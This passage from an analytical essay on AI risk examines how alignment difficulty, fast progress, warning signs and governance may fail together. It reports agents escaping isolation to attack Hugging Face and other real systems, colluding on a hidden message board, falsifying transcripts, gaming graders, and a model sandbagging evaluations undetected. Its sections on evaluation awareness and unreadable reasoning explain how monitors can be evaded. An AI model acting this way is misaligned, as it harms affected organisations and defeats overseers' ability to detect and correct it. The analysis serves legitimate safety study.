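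| Debate | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The first three methods in the table each fail under at least five of the six technical conditions, while the two with a high alignment tax fail under fewer than half. If capabilities become extreme and developers refuse the tax, representation engineering is the only method that does not fail. It is an exception to the pattern because it has a low tax but fails under only two technical conditions. If systems also deceive their overseers early, it fails too.

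Dangerous generalisation defeats every method except Scientist AI, which is one of the two methods ruled out by refusing the tax. Together, these two conditions defeat all seven methods. If abilities do generalise further than values, the five low-tax methods fail however slowly AI progresses.

Dung and Mai think that combining debate with representation engineering would prevent almost all the failures. In the table, dangerous generalisation is the only single condition that defeats both. But the combination helps only if one method still works when the other fails. Both would fail in a world where deception emerges early, which defeats representation engineering, and checking is hard, which defeats debate.

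The marks in the table are judgements rather than measurements, and they don't always match Dung and Mai's text. Dung and Mai mark the effect of extreme capability on Scientist AI as unclear, but in the text they call it a failure mode, since a highly capable system might develop goals of its own or manipulate people even without such goals. They mark iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but write that it may be prone to both. For representation engineering, they list dangerous generalisation as a weakness in the table and the main analysis, but in the discussion they describe deception as its only weakness.

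The text also separates two problems that the table combines in its capability column. AI ratings and weaker supervisors fail if capability jumps suddenly, because the evaluator might be too far behind the system it evaluates. Human ratings and debate fail because people can't judge systems far beyond their own ability, whether those systems arrive suddenly or over fifty years. Jumps therefore account for only two of the four failures in this column. In a world with jumps and no willingness to pay, human ratings, representation engineering and perhaps debate would still be available until AI got too far ahead of people.

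Fast AI progress could also hurt the methods that pass this test. According to Dung and Mai, no state-of-the-art system has been trained by iterated amplification, and Scientist AI needs new designs and training from scratch. They suggest keeping alternative methods in reserve in case conditions change, but fast progress could leave too little time to develop a method that would otherwise have worked.

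### Why the two might be unrelated

Economists studying whether AI could speed up its own development have to estimate how much each improvement helps produce the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. In their model this happens if:

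(return to research) × (research effort gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%. None of the three quantities measures how an AI's goals generalise or whether people can check its work. Better algorithms might be easy to find even if honesty training works perfectly, or hard to find even if it fails. So if "difficult" refers to how much work alignment requires, there is little reason to expect it to correlate with the speed of AI progress.

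The same automation could also speed up safety research. Suppose aligning a new generation of AI has a 50% chance of requiring two months of work at today's pace, a 30% chance of requiring nine months, and a 20% chance of requiring ten years. These probabilities are the same whether AI progresses quickly or slowly.

| | Generation every 12 months | Every 3 months, alignment research 4 times faster | Every 3 months, alignment research 2 times faster |
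|---|---|---|---|
| Work possible per generation, at today's pace | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Chance that it is enough | 80% | 80% | 50% |

If alignment research speeds up as much as AI progress does, the premises about alignment and gradual progress are independent. If it speeds up only half as much, they are correlated, even though faster progress doesn't make the problem harder. In that case, with a 25% chance of fast progress, alignment would fail 27.5% of the time overall, and 45% of those failures would happen when progress is fast. If alignment research sped up more than capability research, the correlation could be negative.

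The strength of the correlation depends on how likely the middle, nine-month case is. Speed makes no difference if alignment takes two months or ten years, because developers would succeed in the first case and fail in the second at either speed. If the two-month case had a 75% probability and the nine-month case only 5%, fast progress would lower the chance of success from 80% to 75%. People who are certain that alignment is trivial, or that it is nearly impossible, therefore have little reason to think speed affects whether it succeeds.

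Difficult alignment could also slow AI progress, because AIs that cheat make automated research less productive. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Such behaviour weakens the link between hard alignment and fast progress, but probably only slightly, because companies have a commercial reason to fix faults that spoil their own research, and faults that don't interfere with it wouldn't slow progress.

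### Using AI to solve a problem of unknown difficulty

Whether alignment research can keep pace depends on how much of it AI can do. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that already help build their successors can also help with alignment research. The reason to try is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. Automated researchers could finish quickly if it is easy, and if it is hard, it may take more work than people could do by themselves. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that automated experiments could improve the methods for evaluating automated research, such as ways to detect scheming.

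Another part of the case against is that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so developers can't tell how much research is enough. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the work could go badly wrong even if AI researchers don't sabotage it. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that have no clear standard of success. Capability research mostly has clear feedback, because researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to cause a disaster, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and must judge what the results imply.

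Those judgements are where human reviewers are least reliable. Training an AI researcher on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't expect from a researcher, or offer arguments that people can't follow. And because copies of one model share their training, their errors are likely to be correlated, so a hundred reassuring results may provide little more evidence than a few. Treating these results as independent is the same error as multiplying the failure rates of safeguards that fail in the same circumstances.

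Bowkis and colleagues give a historical example of how long it can take scientists to correct a mistake. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. That delay did little harm, but an AI company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone found a similar mistake about alignment.

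A false report of success is therefore the worst outcome for the plan, since developers who know they have failed can still stop. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and automated research always produces a report of success if it is easy. If it also produces one in 10% of the hard cases, a report of success leaves a 9% chance that alignment is hard. If it produces one in 60% of them, the chance is 38%. The value of the report depends on how often research goes wrong without anyone noticing, which is hard to measure for the same reason the research is hard to check.

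Experiments so far have mostly avoided this problem by choosing tasks that can be scored. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger experiment in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results, while a separate program scored them.

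For all ten, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

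Chen and colleagues caution that this was not a direct comparison. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. The study's check for lost ability could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The improved models did worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, so some of the methods may have a safety tax that the experiment was too small to confirm.

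The test closest to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the early Opus 158. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early Opus's score in an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is a striking result for 2,400 training examples, but the test doesn't show whether the method would work across a larger gap in capability.

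*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the same paper with a more cautious title, acknowledges that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. We also don't know whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The agents trained each model for about 30 minutes, so they could try many ideas. Chen and colleagues expect that some more serious failures will appear only when AI works for days at a time, and that testing a fix will then take many long runs. They worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In the earlier calculation, this is the case where alignment research speeds up less than AI progress does.

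### How fast is progress now?

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. At the faster rate, it doubles twice in six months, about the time Leike's improvements to Anthropic's models took. But METR corrected its method in March 2026, lowering the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, published in May, was at least 16 hours, so the trend has become hard to read.

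We can't tell from the trend whether AI is speeding up its own progress, because companies have also been spending more on computing power and staff. To isolate AI's effect, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, since research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch index. One extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15% to lead to another.

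They think the real figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so each point helps produce a little more than half of the next. Feedback that weak adds to progress but can't sustain acceleration by itself. They also think the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

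This conclusion depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. That would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below their 9%. But if the gain in productivity was twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, it comes to only about 4% per point, below either threshold. The data therefore suggest that AI is not yet driving a self-sustaining acceleration, but they don't rule it out. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger.

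In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and a first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, such as shortages of data or computing power, but find none of the evidence overwhelming and can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes how economic growth pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste.

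Forecasters have also doubted a sudden acceleration. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up research is newer than the study.

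A jump wouldn't require self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until another part limits further progress. Suppose training has two stages that use equal computing power, and AI reduces one stage's use to nearly zero. Training becomes about twice as efficient, and then progress slows again. They estimate that this doubling would add about 4.5 points on the Epoch index, compared with the one-point difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A temporary spurt could therefore open a much wider gap between a system and its supervisor than the one in Anthropic's experiment.

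They also think AI is likely to speed up narrow, easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, before other work. That would speed up the crisp parts of alignment research but leave the fuzzy parts behind. Capability research has more crisp work, so it would probably gain more. This is the best reason in the recent evidence to expect fast progress and failed alignment to go together, but it is an argument about the nature of the work, not a measurement of how fast capability and alignment research progress.

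### How strong is the link?

Fast progress and failed alignment probably go together, but how strongly depends on the kind of speed. Large jumps in capability between generations would do the most damage, because weaker systems could no longer supervise stronger ones, and companies would probably rely on that supervision to automate alignment research. Successive models are still close in capability, so this is a possible future danger rather than a current trend. Short intervals between generations would also make alignment failure more likely, but only if safety research speeds up less than AI progress does. The experiments suggest that safety research can keep up where misbehaviour is easy to measure, but provide no evidence that it can elsewhere.

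The other mechanisms imply little or no correlation. Human ratings fail against sufficiently superhuman systems even if those systems take decades to arrive. Poorly generalising values would also be a problem at any speed, so they imply no correlation unless they share a cause with sudden progress. The return to research has no known connection with how hard it is to give an AI the right goals.

Alignment could therefore still be easy in a world with fast AI progress. The earlier example assumed that safeguards fail 10% of the time in easy worlds and 80% of the time in hard ones, and speed alone doesn't justify a difference that large for alignment methods. Someone who gives alignment an 80% chance of success under gradual progress has good reason to give it less under fast progress, but could defend anything from a slightly lower figure to the 50% used in the calculation above. People would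 disagree mainly about how likely it is that alignment is hard enough to need the extra time gradual progress allows, but easy enough for that time to help.

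## Are warning signs weaker where the danger is greater?

Alignment failures are easier to see in some hard worlds than in others. In a loud hard world, AI systems openly and often cheat on tasks and ignore limits, and each correction fixes only part of the problem. In a silent hard world, corrections work no better, but the systems behave well in tests, so nobody learns of the danger until serious harm occurs.

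In a loud hard world, the faults that make alignment hard also produce warning signs. The premise of early warning then holds even though the premise of tractable alignment fails, and people can at least stop using systems they can't fix. In a silent hard world, those faults produce no warning signs, so both premises fail.

Suppose alignment fails in 20% of worlds, and testing reveals the danger in time in 90% of those. If that rate is the same in every such world, the danger goes unnoticed in 20% × 10% = 2% of all worlds. But if half of the worlds where alignment fails are silent, and testing reveals the danger in only 10% of those, it goes unnoticed in 10% × 10% + 10% × 90% = 10% of all worlds. A developer who had measured the 90% rate on models that hide nothing would underestimate the chance of missing the danger by a factor of five.

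### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of test cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a single experimental training run. This measure of evaluation awareness misses any case where the model recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

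An invented example shows how much this could distort a safety score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases but only 1% of the cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, they measure 8.1%, which is still close to the true rate. If it recognised 90%, they would measure 1.9% and think the model had become five times safer, even though it still misbehaved in 10% of ordinary cases.

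Researchers can also look for signs that a model recognizes a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell test prompts from prompts typical of real use. The probes scored above 0.7 on all six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores are modest, and the probes might partly be detecting the writing style of tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

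A model's ability to recognise a test is harmless unless it changes what the model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests, which inflated their safety scores. The link may not be causal, because a request that looks contrived may prompt both a refusal and a remark about testing. Better evidence that awareness itself affects behaviour comes from experiments, also cited in the paper, in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of a test and this changed how readily it complied with harmful requests.

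Evaluation awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. Evaluation awareness alone is therefore not enough to produce a silent hard world. Systems would also have to behave worse in ordinary use than under test, in ways that users and monitors failed to notice.

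### Reasoning that people can no longer read

Most advanced models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers use automated monitors to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. If it is readable, it can expose a model that recognises a test, because the model may write down that it is being tested and what it plans to do about it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's reasoning as harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The trade outlet Forkast reports a control score of 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors detecting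 it, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

Most of these results come from adversarial tests, so they show what Astra can do when asked, not how it behaves unasked. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and concludes that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The company still takes the trend seriously, and the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* calls the decrease "substantial".

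According to the same safety overview, Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on how often the monitors notice misbehaviour as well as how often it happens. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitors caught 80, while they caught 40 cases from Astra. Astra might have misbehaved 50 times if the monitors were as good as before, or 100 times if they were half as good. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that detection fell by half, and monitors can see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. Still, a fall in flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the reasoning became harder to read at the same time.

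Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. Astra's looped design repeats some of its internal processing, and the experts expect other companies to copy and extend the design until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. If he is right, many companies could lose the ability to read their models' reasoning at about the same time, and their monitors would then fail together.

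### The loud warnings of 2026

During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves) at OpenAI got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. An unreleased research model, running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, was mainly responsible.

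OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. They spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

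Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be completed as intended. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents were trying to get a passing score from an automated grader, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside the scope of their task, but took part anyway.

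The agents also researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the grader would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. Investigators were able to find these entries, which suggests that concealment is still clumsy and fits Shah's expectation that AI systems will fail in lesser ways first. But the 7% excludes any falsification that went undetected. METR also warns that its data didn't include all the relevant activity, and that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

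OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached the real systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

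Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking in all four of its runs, even after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Mythos 5's mistaken belief that it was in a test made its behaviour worse, as *EvalDetectBench* suggests can happen.

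The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in a cybersecurity exercise with seven models, described in its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a real open-source program and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

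AISI found no resulting harm and lists reasons for caution. Its staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against misuse, and an error in some runs made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. But in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended, so the error doesn't fully explain the behavior.

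Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. OpenAI had published six more cases that month under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency announced that AI companies had told it of agents exceeding their assigned tasks and reaching the live systems of several Indian organisations. Aryan writes in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that none of these organisations had detected the access. An unnamed official quoted in The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* said the damage was relatively limited because the AI companies found the activity in their own reviews.

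On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the capabilities index, looking for confidential information. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand account in Russian, a company called Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

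OpenAI disclosed a much quieter case on 18 November. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the company suspects, but is not certain, that the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. If so, a safeguard helped cause the agent's dangerous behaviour.

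Few of the affected organisations noticed anything, though Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. In most cases the companies and institutes running the agents discovered the incidents, often by reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI used automated monitors of that reasoning to find that unauthorised communication had been increasing during training. Anthropic knew that Opus 4.7 had recognised a real target because the model wrote this down. The warning signs of 2026 were clear partly because people could still read what the agents wrote, and Astra's results suggest that they may not be able to rely on this for much longer.

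### Too little time between the sign and the harm

A warning is useful only if people have time to notice it, understand it and respond before the harm becomes irreversible. Fast AI progress could leave too little time for this even if no system hid anything.

| Incident | First known unsanctioned act | Staff work out what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 May | 19–20 July |
| Anthropic's tests | April | 24 July |
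| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July |

AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. At OpenAI, people saw signs long before they understood them. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't finish a training task tried to get around its restrictions, and on 12 May another left the first message for other agents. A team at the company observed some of this activity in late May. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. The staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, the company repaired the affected system and resumed its tests. The leaders of the response didn't yet know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

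The agents broke into Hugging Face a few days later. The first known act came 72 days before the discovery on 19 July. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats them as warnings the company missed.

How much a 72-day delay matters depends on how quickly the danger grows. Suppose a system able to cause irreversible harm can complete tasks eight times as long as one able to cause a recoverable incident. At the rate METR measured in January 2026, task length doubles every 89 days, so the three doublings would take about nine months and leave more than six months to respond after the delay. If task length doubled every 30 days, they would take three months and leave 18 days. If a single jump in capability covered the whole eightfold increase, there would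 be no time between the two systems in which to respond.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has estimated this interval at 6 to 12 months. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes his warning in September that by then a more capable group of agents behaving like those in July could take over the entire internet. If he is right, a delay as long as OpenAI's would use up 20% to 40% of that time. His estimate is a forecast from someone arguing for slower development, and METR's investigators made no such prediction in their report. But it shows how the premises of gradual progress and early warning can fail together, because people take weeks to understand what they are seeing.

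### What an incident or a quiet year should change

By Bayes' rule, an incident or a quiet year raises the probability of the kinds of world where it was more likely, just as the failure of a safeguard does. Suppose easy worlds have a probability of 80%, and loud and silent hard worlds 10% each, and that the chance of a serious incident in a given year is 90% in loud hard worlds and 10% in the other two.

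| Kind of world | At the start | After a quiet year | After a year with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 87.8% | 44.4% |
| Loud hard | 10% | 1.2% | 50.0% |
| Silent hard | 10% | 11.0% | 5.6% |

A quiet year nearly rules out the loud hard world but makes the silent hard world slightly more likely. Quiet years are as common in silent hard worlds as in easy ones, so easy worlds remain eight times as likely as silent hard ones. However many quiet years follow, the probability of a hard world can't fall below one in nine, or 11.1%.

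How reassuring this is depends on how someone divides the 20% between loud and silent hard worlds.

| View of hard worlds | At the start | After one quiet year | After two quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are loud | 20% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Half are loud, half silent | 20% | 12.2% | 11.2% |
| All are silent | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Someone who has ruled out the silent hard world can reasonably become confident after a year or two without incidents, while someone who thinks every hard world is silent should learn nothing from those years. Two people can therefore disagree about what the same quiet record means, even if they started with the same estimate of the danger and both updated correctly.

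Incidents may also be common in easy worlds. Developers test unfinished models with safeguards switched off, connect them to the internet by mistake and give them impossible tasks, and most of the 2026 cases involved at least one of these. If the probability of an incident in an easy world is 50% and the other figures stay the same, the probability of a hard world remains 20% whether or not the year has an incident, because incidents are equally common in easy worlds and in hard worlds as a whole. Only the balance between the two kinds of hard world changes. After an incident, the loud kind has a probability of 18% and the silent kind 2%, and after a quiet year these are reversed.

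The strength of the 2026 evidence depends on how often an easy world would produce incidents like these. Anthropic describes its cases as mostly operational failures, and its newest model stopped, which suggests that such incidents could be fairly common in an easy world. The attack on Hugging Face should raise the probability of a hard world more than Anthropic's cases do, because hundreds of agents continued for days and some had noted that they were probably exceeding their task. The number of reports is a poor guide, since it also rises when companies search their records or adopt new disclosure rules.

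Some alarms have nothing to do with AI. After several American companies and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages in November, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that a contact in the technology industry believed superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity. False alarms like this one are about equally likely however dangerous AI is, so they should hardly change our estimate of the danger.

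A year with many incidents would also not show that the silent hard world has become unlikely. Today's models may misbehave openly in every kind of world, and what matters is whether later, more dangerous models do. If the probability of an incident in 2026 were 90% in both silent and loud hard worlds and 10% in easy worlds, an incident would raise the probability of the silent hard world from 10% to 35%.

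Correcting today's faults could even help bring about that change. Suppose a model has 100 faults, 80 of which show up in tests, and training removes 72 of those 80. Of the 28 faults left, 20 don't show up in tests. The number that testers can find has fallen by 90%, but the total has fallen by only 72%, and the hidden share has grown from 20% to 71%. The corrections were still worth making, but most of the remaining faults would give no warning, and the test results overstate how much the model has improved.

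Evidence can distinguish an easy world from a silent hard one only if it is more likely in one than in the other. An audit that suppressed a model's recognition of tests, or read its internal activity directly, might provide such evidence. Suppose the audit would find something wrong in 60% of hard worlds, silent or loud, and raise a false alarm in 5% of easy ones. If it found nothing after the quiet year in the first table, the probability of a hard world would fall from 12.2% to 5.5%. Nobody knows whether any existing audit would find 60% of hidden dangers. To measure an audit's detection rate, researchers would need examples of systems that had successfully hidden something. They plant faults in models for practice, but these may be easier to find than the ones a future system would hide.

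## Does governance fail in the same worlds?

A warning prevents a disaster only if a company stops training or using the dangerous system, or a government makes it stop. Difficult alignment, fast progress and a lack of clear evidence each make this less likely, so governance may fail in the worlds where people most need it. But visible danger also gives people a reason to act that they would lack in a safer world.

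### Hard alignment makes caution expensive

When alignment is hard, the safety tax is probably high, and companies racing each other can't bear much of it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose that making a system safe takes one extra month in an easy world and nine in a hard one. A company with a three-month lead can accept a one-month delay and still be first. A nine-month delay would put it six months behind, so it would probably accept this only if a law imposed the same delay on its rivals.

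Such a law would create the same problem between countries. A nine-month delay would use up most of a 12-month lead over China and more than erase a 6-month lead, so American legislators would be reluctant to impose it without an agreement with China. A company's own decision is enough for safety in the easy world, while the hard world requires a national law and probably a treaty. Governance could therefore fail more often in hard worlds even if executives and officials were equally competent in every world.

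Companies have a reason to be careful, since a catastrophe would destroy them too. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but point out that a company keeps the rewards of powerful AI while everyone shares the risk, and that its rivals go on creating risk if it stops. Fudan University reports the same reasoning behind a proposal for laboratories in several countries to pause together, with checks that they have all stopped. Racing may also speed up AI progress and leave less time for alignment research. If so, it is a shared cause of failure for three of the four premises.

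### Laws need time and evidence

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If a law takes 18 months to draft and pass, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about sevenfold in that time at the rate METR estimates for the period since 2019, and about seventyfold at its rate since 2024. Legislators can reduce the problem by writing general duties into the law and letting an agency update the details, but they still have to pass the law before the danger arrives.

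Governments also have to agree that there is a danger. Cappelen and colleagues list the lack of this consensus as the first obstacle to a ban on more powerful AI, and quote an April 2024 interview in which Amodei compared AI with the world wars. He said governments could get industries to do unprofitable things in wartime because everyone understood that there was an emergency, whereas with AI there was only "a line on a graph". An official who takes the danger seriously still has to persuade colleagues and voters, and in a silent hard world there would be no incident to show them. This is the most direct way for early warning and governance to fail together.

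### Is general competence a common cause?

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) blames general incompetence for the correlation between his requirements. Such incompetence could affect every premise that depends on people. His main example is the American response to COVID-19, in which he says the federal government banned private tests, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. The pandemic was a warning and the response to it was poor, so he considers it wishful thinking to hope that an AI accident will make people act sensibly.

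He also suspects that people overrate the fields they don't work in. Technical researchers see the disarray in their own field but imagine that policy experts have things under control, and policy experts imagine the same about technical researchers. If he is right, a researcher who gives alignment a 40% chance of success and governance an 80% chance may be too optimistic about governance because they know less about it.

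The comparison with COVID-19 is weaker than it looks. The same government that obstructed testing also paid for the rapid development of vaccines, and regulators authorised the first ones within a year of the outbreak. Competence therefore varied a lot within one government's response to one crisis, and a common cause that varies so much produces only a moderate correlation. Soares also chose a single case. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Substitutes were fairly cheap, which suggests that the cost of acting may matter as much as governments' competence.

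Controlling a pandemic also requires hundreds of millions of people to change their behaviour. Restricting the most powerful AI would mainly involve a few companies and the supply of specialised chips, which Cappelen and colleagues note are scarce and very difficult to manufacture. But those companies want to continue and have a commercial reason to, unlike people who spread a virus.

Grossi uses COVID-19 to make nearly the opposite point to Soares. Governments closed borders, households kept sick members apart, and individuals washed their hands and wore masks. He considers these three groups of measures independent, since a person can wash their hands whether or not the border is open. But Soares's complaint about protective equipment shows that a failure can spread from one group to another, because people who trusted the official advice were less likely to wear masks. Independent measures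 offer even less protection against AI, since a household can do little about a dangerous system in a distant data centre.

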